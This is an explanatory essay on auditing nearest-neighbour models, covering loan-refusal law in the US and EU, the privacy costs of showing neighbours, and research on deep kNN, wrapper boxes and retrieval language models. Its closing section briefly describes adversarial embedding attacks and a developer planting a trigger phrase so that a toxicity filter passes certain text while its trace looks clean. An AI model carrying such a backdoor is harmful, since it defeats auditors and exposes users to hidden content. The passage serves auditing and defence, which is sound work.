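The trace also does not show that, with debt payments at 40%, the scaled model refuses the applicant at any income. A higher income moves the applicant further from approval, because the refused record has the higher income of the two. This would matter less with thousands of records, but the same behaviour could remain wherever the bank once refused a few high earners for reasons missing from the table, such as a forged payslip. An auditor would find these cases only by varying the inputs.

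### The reasons the bank has to give

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), the American law against discrimination in lending, also entitles refused applicants to reasons. Regulation B sets out the details, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulation, publishes an official commentary on it. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the bank must notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses the loan, it must disclose the principal reasons, which must accurately describe the factors it "actually considered or scored". The bank doesn't have to give a fixed number of reasons, but the commentary advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

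A list of neighbours does not meet this standard. "Your application resembled one that we refused" refers to another customer's file and names no factor in the applicant's own. To understand the decision, the applicant would also need to know why the bank refused B.

The commentary describes two acceptable methods for choosing the reasons. One compares the applicant's score on each factor with the average among people who only just passed. Suppose the pass mark is 60, and the applicant gets 25 points for income and 15 for the debt ratio, while people who narrowly passed averaged 28 and 34. The applicant is 3 points below the average on income and 19 below on the debt ratio, so the lender cites the debt ratio in the notice. The other method uses the average of all applicants instead.

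kNN awards no points for separate factors, so the bank has to adapt the method. It could measure the gap between the applicant and the approved records on the model's own scale. Here A is the only approved record, and the gaps are 0.02 for income and 0.40 for the debt ratio. The debt ratio is again the principal reason, and it survives a check by controlled changes. If the auditor lowers the ratio to 30%, the model approves the loan, whereas raising the income to A's $52,000 makes no difference. A bank that used raw units would get gaps of 2,000 and 20, and would cite income in nearly every refusal. The distance function therefore affects the stated reason as well as the decision.

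It is unclear whether a regulator would accept this adaptation. The commentary describes two methods and allows any other that produces substantially similar results, but both methods assume a system that scores each factor.

An applicant may learn little even from a correct notice. The bank does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against them. In the commentary's example, it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Our applicant might read only "debt payments relative to income", and not learn that the bank would have approved the loan if the ratio had been below about 31%.

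Howso's idea is to return "uncertain" when the neighbours disagree. If a loan officer then reviews the file and refuses the loan, the commentary treats this as a combined system in which the score fell into a grey band, and the notice must give reasons from both stages. The bank would need a record of what the officer considered, which a log of neighbours does not contain.

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB took the position that lenders must give specific reasons for a refusal even if their models are too complex for them to identify those reasons. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that lenders may not just tick the closest reason on a sample form. If an algorithm refuses someone because of their profession, for example, "insufficient projected income" would probably be too vague.

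Neither circular is in force, because the CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents (Federal Register, 2025). It explained that guidance should reduce the burden on companies and that it was cutting its enforcement to what statutes require, but it called the withdrawal "not necessarily final". The circulars had only interpreted the regulation, and the rules on notices have not changed. A bank that uses a neural network must therefore still give specific and accurate reasons, although the CFPB is less inclined than before to insist on it.

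### How hard it is to compute a reason

On a scorecard, finding the principal reason for a refusal takes a few subtractions. kNN combines all the features into one distance, and separating their effects can be difficult. In *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2025) worked out how difficult this is. They consider calling kNN self-explanatory too simple, because someone who sees the nearest records, each with hundreds of features, still does not know which features mattered.

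They study two kinds of explanation. A sufficient reason is a set of features whose values alone determine the decision, so anyone who shares those values gets the same outcome. In the scaled loan example, the debt ratio is a sufficient reason because at 40% the bank refuses the loan whatever the applicant's income. Income is not, because an applicant with an income of $50,000 and little debt gets the loan.

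A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change to the applicant that would have reversed the decision. In the loan example, the change is to a debt ratio of 31.4% and an income of about $46,700. The calculation is correct, but following it as advice would mean earning $3,300 less. A bank would have to require that income not fall, and the smallest change would then be to a debt ratio of just under 31.1% at the present income.

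Barceló and colleagues prove that finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard. In the worst case, every known exact method can take time that grows exponentially with the number of features. The proof converts a puzzle called vertex cover into a lending table. The puzzle is to choose as few towns as possible on a road map so that every road has a chosen town on at least one end.

1. Each town becomes a yes/no feature.
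2. Each road becomes a refused record, with "yes" for its two towns and "no" for all others.
3. Each refused record gets two approved companions, each with only one of the two "yes" answers.
4. The applicant answers "no" to everything. The approved records are nearer, so the bank approves.

Suppose some of the applicant's "no" answers are fixed and the rest can vary. If neither of a road's towns has a fixed answer, both answers can change to "yes", which reproduces a refused record exactly. If every road has at least one town with a fixed answer, an approved companion is always nearer than the refused record. The fixed answers therefore guarantee approval exactly when they solve the puzzle, so a fast way to find the smallest reason would also solve the puzzle quickly, and nobody has found a fast way to do that.

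For less ambitious goals, the difficulty depends on the distance function and on k:

| Task | Straight-line distance | Sum of the differences, or yes/no features |
|---|---|---|
| Find the smallest sufficient reason | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Find a sufficient reason with no superfluous feature | polynomial time for a fixed k | polynomial time for k = 1, intractable from k = 3 |
| Find the nearest counterfactual | polynomial time for a fixed k | NP-hard |

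The method for straight-line distance runs in polynomial time, but it can still require a very large number of checks. It divides the space of possible applicants into regions and checks each one. With 500 approved and 500 refused records and k = 1, there are 500 regions to check for an approval. With k = 5, there are up to 2.6 trillion, one for each choice of three approved and two refused records.

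In practice, however, Barceló and colleagues obtained explanations for k = 1 in under two minutes on tables with hundreds of features and thousands of records, even for the NP-hard problems. Loan applications are also smaller than the cases that are hard in theory. A form with 20 features has only 6,195 different sets of one to four features, and for small k a computer can test them all. But it might find that none of these sets is sufficient, because the shortest complete reason for a refusal could include nine features.

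The proofs do not directly cover the Howso Engine, because it uses a different distance measure and gives its records unequal weights. Finding its boundary values is an easier problem, since only one feature changes at a time. For this applicant, the boundary value for the debt ratio would be about 31%, which is the useful figure.

### What bank supervisors expect of the model

Each notice under Regulation B deals with one applicant, so a bank could send accurate notices while using a poor model. The supervisors who examine banks issue guidance on the model as a whole. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their 2011 guidance, known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

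SR 26-2's definition of a model most likely includes kNN. The definition excludes simple spreadsheet calculations, and kNN's arithmetic would fit in a spreadsheet, but kNN also relies on the statistical assumption that similar applicants will have similar outcomes. Three ideas in the guidance are relevant to the loan, and all three were already in SR 11-7.

Conceptual soundness concerns the design. A reviewer examines the main modelling choices, the assumptions and the selection of data, and documents the result. Our bank would have to explain where the divisors 100,000 and 50 came from, why it uses a single neighbour, and why a higher income can count against an applicant. A reviewer can understand all of this in an afternoon, but it would be hard to give a comparable account of a large neural network.

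Under SR 26-2, reviewers may use "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" where examining a model's theoretical construction is less practical. A bank could measure which inputs most affect its neural network's output, compare the network with a simpler model, and present both results as evidence. The guidance therefore does not bar opaque models, and a bank cannot cite it as a reason to buy an instance-based one.

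Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with what later happened, such as by counting how many of the borrowers it rated safe went on to default. The method is the same for kNN and a neural network, and being easy to read does not make up for worse predictions.

Effective challenge is critical review by people with the expertise to find faults, the independence to be objective, and the standing in the bank to get changes made. With kNN, more people can probably do this. A loan officer with no training in statistics can look at record B and object that the income it lists came from a seasonal job. The bank would still need statisticians to judge the model as a whole.

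SR 26-2 states that it sets no enforceable standards. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act if poor management of models leads to illegal or unsafe practices. It also protects the bank more than the applicant, since it defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. A bank that wrongly refuses a thousand creditworthy people forgoes some interest, but its accounts will not show this as a loss.

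The guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents. If a bank has a language model read applications and recommend refusals, the bank gets no specific instructions for validating that model, only a reminder to apply its general risk management. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announces plans for a request for information on banks' use of such systems. It also rescinds the OCC's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models.

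Many banks buy their models, and SR 26-2 warns that a vendor may not disclose its code, data or methodology. The bank should still understand the design and check the results. Howso's published code helps here, though published code would be equally useful for a neural network.

### Past refusals, proxies and the end of the effects test

The label "refused" on record B reflects a loan officer's decision, and nobody knows whether B would have repaid. As with Howso's house loan, the model will repeat any bias in such decisions. The withdrawn circular 2023-03 quoted a warning from the CFPB and three other agencies about datasets that "incorporate historical bias".

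The bank could use repayment as the label instead. But B never received a loan, so the table would omit B and contain only people whom the bank's officers had approved. An applicant who resembles B would then have only distant neighbours. Outcomes analysis has the same gap, because refused applicants have no repayment outcome to compare. To fill this gap, the bank could approve a small random sample of the people the model would refuse and see who repays. This costs money, but it produces the missing labels for any kind of model.

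Past discrimination can also enter through proxies, which are features that look neutral but carry the same information as a protected one, as postcode can for race. Instance-based models allow a simple check for proxies. If a minority makes up 10% of the stored records but, on average, seven of a minority applicant's ten nearest neighbours, the features evidently still sort people by group. The auditor then knows which features to examine, though the result does not prove discrimination, because incomes may differ between the groups. The check requires knowing each person's group, and Regulation B limits which protected characteristics lenders may collect.

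What the auditor should do with such a finding changed in 2026. From 1977 Regulation B recognised an "effects test". A lending practice with no discriminatory intent could still be illegal if it disproportionately harmed a protected group, unless it met a legitimate business need that less harmful means could not reasonably meet as well. Suppose the bank's model predicts repayment equally well whether a point of debt counts as $2,000 or as $400. At $2,000 it approves 60% of white and 45% of Black applicants, and at $400 it approves 58% and 54%. Under the effects test, a bank that kept the $2,000 rate would have risked breaking the law, because it had a less harmful alternative that worked as well.

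The CFPB removed the test with effect from 21 July 2026, arguing that the statute had never provided for it. The NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, a critical analysis by a consumer law group, quotes the new commentary, which prohibits neutral criteria only where they act as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals". Under the new rule, the same gap in approval rates does not by itself breach Regulation B, so the auditor needs evidence of intent. The stored records are unlikely to contain any. The minutes and e-mails of the people who chose the features and the divisors are better places to look.

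The effects test still applies under other laws. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act, which applies to mortgages and other loans secured on a home, covers discriminatory effects. Several states have similar laws. The bank's $2,000 rate might therefore be open to challenge if our applicant wants a mortgage, but not if they want a car loan in a state without such a law. Lenders are challenging New Jersey's new rule on disparate effects in court, as Romero (2026) reports in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*. They object that the rule pushes them towards decisions that take race into account.

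The National Fair Housing Alliance has asked a court in Washington, D.C. to annul the federal change. The National Urban League and an association of community developers filed another suit in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The NCLC is among the plaintiffs' lawyers in that case, so it is not a neutral source on the rule. Whatever the courts decide, an audit report on a lending model should record the group differences, since the standard may change again while the model is in use.

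### European duties and their dates

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those for detecting fraud. Three of the resulting duties apply directly to the refused loan.

Article 10 requires training records to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors, and the provider must examine them for bias. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it into use under its own name, so a bank that builds its own model is a provider. In kNN the training records stay in use, so a mistake in record B can still cause a refusal years later, but the bank can correct it immediately. Making the data representative is harder, because a table limited to the bank's past borrowers does not represent the people who now apply.

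Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically. Providers and deployers (organisations that use the system) generally have to keep the logs for at least six months, and banks keep them as part of the records that financial law already requires. For credit scoring, the Act does not list what each entry must contain. A log with the date, the applicant's data and the word "refused" might comply under a lenient reading, but nobody could reproduce the decision without the table and distance function used that day.

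Article 86 gives anyone significantly affected by such a decision the right to have the deployer explain, clearly and meaningfully, the system's role and the main elements of the decision. As under Regulation B, a bare list of neighbours would probably not be enough. The bank would also have to say whether the model decided alone or a loan officer could overrule it.

Banks originally had to comply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those that control access to essential services such as credit. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the duties on data and logging, and lawyers may disagree about whether it was also postponed.

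Systems already in service before the new date have a grace period until their design changes significantly. This could be awkward to apply to kNN, where every new record changes the model slightly. Replacing the distance function would probably count as a design change, but routinely adding records probably would not.

The amendments also widen the legal basis for using sensitive personal data to detect bias (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). That could make it easier for a European bank to check neighbours' ethnicity as described above.

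Until the AI Act's duties apply, refused applicants in Europe can rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025, in the case of a customer who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the customer is entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a complex formula is not enough. It suggested that an explanation might suffice if it told the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. A bank could say, for example, "With the same income and a debt ratio below 31%, we would have approved the loan." It can produce such an explanation by varying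 the inputs to either kNN or a neural network.

### Showing one customer another customer's file

An explanation by neighbours discloses information about the neighbours. If the bank shows our applicant record B, the applicant learns that someone with an income of $60,000 and a debt ratio of 41% applied for a loan and did not get it. This may be harmless with only two features, but a real table might also hold age, postcode, occupation and number of children. Because the nearest records are chosen for their similarity to the applicant's, they may well belong to people who live in the same town or work for the same employer, and the applicant could sometimes recognise them even with the names removed.

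Someone could also search the table on purpose. A person who knows a colleague's age, postcode and job could submit an application with those details and a guessed income, then read the neighbours the system returns. A record that matches on everything but income is probably the colleague's, and it shows their income and whether they got the loan. An ordinary refusal notice creates less of this risk because it lists only factors in the applicant's own file.

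The bank could blur the records by rounding the figures or showing an average of several neighbours. But the reader would then not see the actual record that decided the case, and if the bank rounds B's debt ratio and income coarsely enough, the reader may be unable to work out why B was nearer than A. The explanation then loses some of the faithfulness that was the reason for choosing kNN.

A better arrangement would give the applicant the factors and the change that would have reversed the decision, and let an auditor under a duty of confidentiality see the records themselves. The Court of Justice took a similar approach in the Dun & Bradstreet case. If an explanation would expose other people's data or a trade secret, the company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the customer may see. The applicant still has to trust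 someone else to read the trace, much as they would with an opaque model.

Privacy law can also conflict with replay. If B asks the bank to erase their data and the bank deletes the row, nobody can replay the refusal that B's record caused, even if the applicant is still disputing that refusal. The GDPR makes exceptions for data that a company is legally obliged to keep or needs for legal claims, so the bank could remove B from the live table and keep a sealed copy for disputes. The bank would need to set this up before the first erasure request arrived, because an auditor cannot recover the missing neighbour from the remaining records.

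## Neural networks that decide by looking up stored examples

The bank could state its distance function as an exchange rate between income and debt because its table had two columns with clear meanings. Photographs and sentences have no such columns. A computer stores a small colour photograph of a dog as a few thousand brightness values, and most of them change if the camera moves slightly, even though the picture still shows the same dog. Counting shared words works no better for sentences. "The film was a waste of an evening" shares seven words with "The film was a highlight of an evening", which expresses the opposite opinion, and none with "I nearly walked out", which expresses a similar one.

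A neural network's embeddings give a better distance, especially those from its later layers. In *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*, Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021) found the nearest training image to each of 1,000 test images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and checked whether its label matched the network's prediction. The labels matched for 33% of the test images with embeddings from the first layer and 88% with embeddings from the last. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the figures were 96% and 99.8%, probably because images of the same digit on a plain background already resemble each other pixel by pixel.

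Several groups of researchers have built hybrids that run k-nearest neighbors, or a similarly simple rule, on a neural network's embeddings. An auditor can see which stored records were used for a prediction, but the network used all of its training data to learn which records to treat as near.

### Deep kNN

*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) describes an early system of this kind, which looks up an input's neighbours at every layer of a network. For each possible label, the system counts the neighbours that have a different label, then compares this count with the counts for several hundred held-out images whose correct labels are known.

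Suppose the network has four layers and the system retrieves 75 neighbours at each, 300 in all. Of these, 30 have a label other than "7". If 150 of 750 held-out images had at least 30 neighbours whose labels differed from the image's correct label, "7" gets a score of 150/750, or 20%. The system predicts the label with the highest score and reports that score as the prediction's credibility.

Deep kNN was almost as accurate as the plain network on MNIST, scoring 99.1% against 99.2%, and slightly more accurate on traffic signs. The credibility score was more useful than the network's own confidence for inputs unlike anything in the training data. When Papernot and McDaniel showed the digit classifier letters of the alphabet, the network's average confidence was 33%, while the average credibility was 6%. An auditor could use low credibility, like low conviction in the Howso Engine, to pick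 out decisions for human review.

Papernot and McDaniel also used neighbours to investigate a known mistake. A popular image classifier labels a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball". The ten nearest training images in that class show basketball players, seven of them black and three white, with a ball in the air. The classifier may have reacted to the ball, to Obama's skin colour or to both, and the ten images fit all three explanations. The researchers then cropped the ball out of the photograph. The prediction changed to "racket", and the new neighbours were white tennis players on grass. The neighbours helped the researchers choose what to test, but the controlled change was needed to show that the ball mattered. The researchers did not rule out that skin colour had also contributed.

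### Wrapper boxes

Searching every layer takes a lot of time and storage, as Su, Li and Lease (2023), in *Interpretable by Design*, point out. Their own method uses a single layer. They call it a wrapper box, and they describe the final version in *Wrapper Boxes* (2024):

1. Train a network on the task in the usual way.
2. Run every training text through the finished network again and save its embedding from the next-to-last layer, averaged over the tokens.
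3. Fit a classic model on the saved embeddings. For kNN, this only means storing them with their labels.
4. For a new text, let the network compute the embedding and the classic model make the decision.

Step 4 does not use the network's last layer, which would normally make the decision. The neighbours therefore faithfully explain the wrapper's decision but not the original network's, and the two decisions sometimes differ. If a company kept using the original network but showed customers the wrapper's neighbours, it would be giving them reasons for the wrapper's decision instead of the one the network had made.

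Su and colleagues tested wrapper boxes on two tasks. In ToxiGen, the model has to decide which of 9,900 statements are toxic. An older language model wrote the statements and people labelled them. In e-SNLI, which has about 550,000 training pairs, the model gets two sentences and has to tell whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The table gives the accuracy of three mid-sized language models, first alone and then with a kNN wrapper in which five neighbours vote.

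| Network | ToxiGen, alone | ToxiGen, with kNN | e-SNLI, alone | e-SNLI, with kNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-large | 80.9% | 81.6% | 90.3% | 90.4% |
| DeBERTa-large | 82.8% | 83.7% | 91.8% | 91.0% |
| Flan-T5-large | 81.4% | 81.4% | 90.9% | 90.2% |

The accuracies are nearly equal, but the errors sometimes differ. DeBERTa caught 74% of the toxic statements alone and 68% with the kNN wrapper, but with the wrapper a larger share of the statements it flagged were toxic. On ToxiGen, every statistically significant difference between a network and its wrappers fit this pattern. An auditor who has already measured the network's error rates by group would have to measure them again for the wrapper.

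The other four models, Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma, were larger, with seven or eight billion parameters each. The wrappers clearly beat these models' own answers. The comparison was uneven, because the wrappers were trained on thousands of labelled examples while the language models were given only a prompt.

The lookup also worked differently for these four. Wrappers fitted directly on the embeddings sometimes did much worse, so Su and colleagues first trained a logistic regression, a simple model that turns each embedding into a score for each label. They then searched for neighbours among the scores. With only two labels, toxic and benign, the scores amount to a single number per statement. Two statements are then neighbours if the regression gives them similar toxicity scores, even if one is about immigrants and the other about football. The five records still determine the vote,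 but an auditor can no longer learn much from them about why the statement received its score.

### Finding the records that would reverse a decision

If a filter blocks someone's post, they might want to know which training records would have to be removed for the decision to change. This search is simple with kNN. Su and colleagues delete the nearest record whose label matches the decision, take the vote again, and repeat until the result changes.

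Suppose the ten records nearest to a blocked post are, in order, six toxic, one benign, one toxic and two benign. The decision is a majority vote of the five nearest, all of which are toxic. It changes once three of the five nearest are benign. The minimum is five deletions, because at most two of the seven toxic records can remain ahead of the third benign one.

With DeBERTa's embeddings, the search succeeded for every test text. The median number of deletions was 211 on ToxiGen, or about 3% of the training records, and 77.5 on e-SNLI. An earlier method, which uses a formula to estimate the effect of deletions on a logistic regression, found a working set for only 27% of the ToxiGen texts. It almost never succeeded on e-SNLI, which has three labels, but it was designed for tasks with two.

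A list of 211 records does little to explain why one post was blocked. Su and colleagues note that a long list can be a good sign, because the decision then does not depend on a few records. For a person contesting the decision, a long list mostly means that pointing out two or three mislabelled records will not help.

The search has another limit, which Su and colleagues acknowledge. They trained the network on all the records, including the 211, and keep its embeddings fixed during the search. Deleting those 211 removes their votes but not their influence on where the network places the new post. The search therefore shows what would have happened without their votes, but someone would have to retrain the network to find out what would have happened if the company had never collected them.

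### Deleting neighbours and retraining

Yadav and Chaudhuri tested whether a test image's nearest training images explain an ordinary network's prediction for it. They took 500 test images from each collection and found the training images nearest to each in the network's last layer. They then deleted these neighbours, retrained the network from scratch and checked whether its prediction for the test image had changed.

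After neighbours were deleted from the training images, between 0.6% and 1% of the predictions changed on MNIST, and about a fifth changed on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 result is weaker evidence that the neighbours mattered than it first appears, because deleting more of them did not increase the share of predictions that changed. With one neighbour deleted out of 50,000 training images, 21.2% of the predictions changed, and with twenty deleted, 19.5% did.

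A more likely cause is chance. Training usually starts from random weights and processes the records in random order, so two networks trained on identical data can disagree about difficult images. Yadav and Chaudhuri report no run in which they retrained without deleting anything, so it is unclear how many of the changes the deletions caused. Another result also points to chance. After they deleted a single neighbour, the error on the CIFAR-10 test image fell in about 70% of cases. It should usually have risen if the neighbour had been supporting the correct answer.

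An auditor who repeats this test needs to add the comparison it lacks, between networks trained on the full data and networks trained without the named records. Suppose the auditor trains twenty of each. If four of the first twenty give a different answer from the deployed model, and five of the second twenty do, the records had no detectable effect. This takes forty training runs for one decision. For a wrapper box, the auditor would also have to recompute all the embeddings after each run, before taking the vote.

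### Networks that name a training record

In *Provenance Networks*, Kayyam, Gopal and Lewis (2025) of the chip company BrainChip tried to build the lookup into the network itself. They suggest that the traceable decisions of such networks could help with audits. They describe two designs, which differ in whether the record the network identifies plays any part in its decision.

In the first design, the network divides into two branches after its early layers. One branch predicts the class. The other has an output for each training image and learns to recognise every training image as itself. For a new image, the system presents the training image with the strongest output as the one behind the prediction. But the class branch doesn't use this result, so replacing the second branch with one that selected images at random would leave every classification the same. The selected image may be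 a helpful comparison, but it is not a faithful explanation of the prediction.

The second design has only the branch that names an image, and the prediction is that image's label. Here the named image does determine the decision, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 30%, compared with 76% to 83% for two versions of the two-branch design. Accuracy rose to 65% when Kayyam and colleagues changed the training so that, half the time, the correct answer was a different image from the same class, chosen at random. However, this change also teaches the network to name arbitrary images of the right class, so the specific image it names is less useful to an auditor.

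Neither design has the main advantage of kNN, which is that deleting a record removes its vote. A provenance network names training images using its weights, so deleting an image from the company's files doesn't change the network, and disabling the output for that image leaves whatever the other weights learned from it. The method also becomes unwieldy as the data grow. With 60,000 training images, the last layer has about 123 million of the network's 129 million weights, and Kayyam and colleagues report that the naming becomes less accurate with more data.

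An auditor could still use the naming branch to check whether a particular photograph was in the training data. After enough training, the branch's confidence is close to total for images it was trained on and much lower for others. Kayyam and colleagues used this difference to tell 5,000 training images from 5,000 new ones almost perfectly on each of four datasets. But a company that wanted to hide its use of a photograph could leave it out when training that branch, so a negative result would prove little.

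### Language models with a datastore

The systems described so far choose from a fixed set of labels, while a language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, added a lookup to a trained language model without training it further. They first ran the model over a collection of text and, for every token, saved a datastore entry containing the token and the embedding of the text before it.

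To continue a new text, the system computes the embedding of the text so far and retrieves the 1,024 nearest entries. An entry at distance *d* gets the weight e^(−*d*), so an entry one unit further away counts for only 37% as much. Dividing by the total and adding up the weights for each token gives a probability, p_kNN. The system mixes this with the language model's own probability, p_LM:

p = λ · p_kNN + (1 − λ) · p_LM

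The number λ lies between 0 and 1. Khandelwal and colleagues chose it by trial on held-out text, and 0.25 worked best for Wikipedia.

One of their examples comes from an article on a New Zealand rugby team that toured Britain in 1888. The text breaks off after "a significant impact on the", and the next word is "development". The language model gave this word a probability of 0.124. The datastore contained a passage about the team's captain with almost the same wording, also followed by "development", and this single entry pushed p_kNN to 0.998. The final probability is

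0.25 × 0.998 + 0.75 × 0.124 = 0.2495 + 0.093 ≈ 0.34.

About 73% of the final probability comes from the lookup, and almost all of that comes from one passage that an auditor can read. In another example, about the years of a U2 tour, the lookup's probability (p_kNN) was 0.959 and the language model's (p_LM) was 0.503. The final probability was 0.62, and only 39% of it came from the lookup.

Only the first term can be traced to particular texts. The 0.093 in the rugby example comes from the weights, which don't show which texts produced it. The passage about the captain may well be one of them, because Khandelwal and colleagues trained the language model on the same articles they put in the datastore. If so, the passage affects the result through both the weights and the datastore, and deleting it from the datastore removes only the second effect.

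The trace is also very long because the system retrieves entries separately for each token. An answer of 200 tokens has more than 200,000 retrieved entries behind it, many of them for words like "of". To save time, the system searches only part of the datastore, and on the larger collections it uses compressed embeddings. It can therefore miss an entry that is closer than the ones it finds. An auditor who wants to replay an answer therefore needs the search index as well as the text.

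The lookup improved the model's predictions, lowering its perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12 on a standard Wikipedia test. Perplexity, the usual measure, is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. In another experiment, looking text up worked better than training on it. Khandelwal and colleagues trained one model on 100 million tokens and gave it a datastore of about 3 billion. It reached a perplexity of 13.73, while a model of the same size trained on all 3 billion tokens reached 15.17.

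The models had 247 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. The storage also grows with every token. At the 64 bytes per embedding that Khandelwal and colleagues used, 3 billion tokens take up about 190 gigabytes. A recent language model may train on 18 trillion tokens, which would take up more than a thousand terabytes.

### Keeping some texts out of the weights

*SILO Language Models* (2023) describes a way to keep a text from affecting both a model's weights and its datastore. The developers trained the weights only on text with permissive licences and put legally risky text, such as copyrighted books, in the datastore. If an author objects, the developer can delete the book from the datastore. Since the weights and the embeddings never depended on the book, deleting it leaves the same system that would have existed without it, provided that no copies or long quotations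 remain elsewhere. Deleting a record from the wrapper boxes does not remove all of its influence, because Su and colleagues trained the network on the same records that the wrapper boxes use to make predictions.

Without the datastore, the SILO model was competitive on the kinds of text its permissive training data covered and fell behind on others. Adding the datastore closed much of the gap to Pythia, a model trained without such restrictions, and sometimes put SILO ahead. The embeddings also worked better on unfamiliar kinds of text than the model's own predictions did, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to use a datastore of texts the network was not trained on. However, the permissive text's influence on the output is no easier to trace than the influence of training data in any other language model. The design makes attribution possible for the texts most likely to lead to lawsuits,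 but an auditor looking for the source of a racial stereotype may find that it came from the weights.

Lower perplexity does not necessarily make a model better at every task. In *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024) tested nearest-neighbour language models on tasks from judging the tone of a text to answering questions that require several steps. The lookup helped when the answer depended on memory, but not when the model had to combine several pieces of information. The models still failed even with perfect retrieval.

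This is plausible given how the lookup works. Suppose someone asks in which country a novel's author was born. One passage in the datastore names the author and another gives the author's birthplace, but there may be no passage that goes directly from the novel to the country. An auditor should therefore expect the best traces for facts and quotations that appear nearly word for word in the stored text. Recommending that a loan be refused requires weighing facts against each other, so it is probably closer to the tasks on which the lookup failed.

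### Letting data owners control their sources

The non-profit OpenMined wants to extend this separation to all the sources of a model. Its 2025 position paper, *AI's data scarcity problem can be solved through existing techniques*, proposes attribution-based control, under which data owners would decide which predictions their data may support and users would decide which sources to rely on. A hospital could allow its records to inform answers to doctors but not to insurers. OpenMined argues that owners would then share far more data.

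According to the paper, ordinary training makes this impossible because it adds everything together. Anyone who sees only the number 7 cannot know whether it came from 1 + 6 or 2 + 5. OpenMined would instead keep specialised knowledge in separate parts, one for each source, and let the model consult them over a network. A shared part would hold what nearly all sources have in common, such as grammar and arithmetic. To decide what belongs there, OpenMined suggests differential privacy, which adds noise and limits how far any one source can affect the result, so that mainly the common patterns remain.

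If knowledge from each source were stored in a separate part of the network, an auditor could test the effect of deleting a source without retraining, by disconnecting it and asking the same question again. But OpenMined lists three assumptions that still need testing: that a network can separate common knowledge from specialised knowledge, that the specialised part can be divided by source, and that the parts can be put back together efficiently.

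Its main evidence that this need not reduce performance is RETRO, a 2022 model with 7.5 billion parameters that matched the much larger GPT-3 by retrieving passages from a database. But RETRO's network reads the retrieved passages and combines them internally, much as the foundation models for tables do with their rows. An auditor can see which passages it retrieved, but to find out how much each one contributed, they have to remove passages and run the model again.

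OpenMined considers attribution less important for the shared part, since nobody owns English grammar. That makes sense for paying or crediting data owners, but it is less convincing for an audit, because prejudices can be common too. If thousands of sources describe nurses as women and engineers as men, the pattern is widespread enough to pass the privacy filter and would end up in the part of the model where nobody can trace it.

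### Whether an auditor can test the embedding

All of these systems depend on an opaque embedding. Each embedding in Khandelwal and colleagues' system consists of 1,024 unlabeled numbers. No one can tell by looking at them that the network gives the name of a religious group as much weight as the rest of the sentence, but an auditor can find this out by experiment.

Controlled changes to the input take the least effort to test. For a toxicity filter with a kNN wrapper, the auditor could take 500 harmless sentences, replace the name of one group with that of another, and count how many votes change. This works for any model, but here the auditor can also look at the neighbours for a clue to the cause. If a harmless sentence about a group has only toxic sentences about the same group as neighbours, the network is probably reacting to the name. Adding harmless sentences about that group to the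 stored examples may fix this, and the auditor can check immediately whether the vote changes. The auditor can also check for proxies, as in the loan table, by counting how often a group's texts have neighbours from the same group.

The auditor can also check how stable the neighbours are by having the developer train the network again from a different random start, then comparing the two networks' lists of neighbours for the same inputs. If the networks are equally accurate but share only one neighbour in five, each list is still a faithful account of its own network's vote, but the records the customer sees depend partly on the random start. Small choices within one network can also matter. When Khandelwal and colleagues took the embedding just before a rescaling step instead of just after it, the perplexity on their validation text rose from 16.06 to 17.06, which undid about half of the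 improvement from the lookup.

These tests only find problems that the auditor thinks to look for, and an attacker can exploit the embedding. Papernot and McDaniel attacked their own system by slightly changing each image so that the first layer gave it nearly the same embedding as an image from another class. The attack succeeded on 20% of the MNIST digits and 70% of a set of photographed house numbers. They note that many of the altered images looked ambiguous to people as well.

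A dishonest developer could similarly train the network to place any text containing a certain phrase among the harmless examples. The filter would then let the text through, and the trace would list five genuine, correctly labelled, harmless records. An auditor who checked those records would find nothing wrong, because the fault would be in the network that selected them.

How much of this an auditor can do depends on their access to the network. An auditor of plain kNN on a table can recompute every neighbour from the records and the distance function. But an auditor of a wrapper box who receives only the records and a list of neighbours cannot confirm that those neighbours were the nearest. To do that, they need the network's weights, or at least a way to get embeddings for texts they choose.

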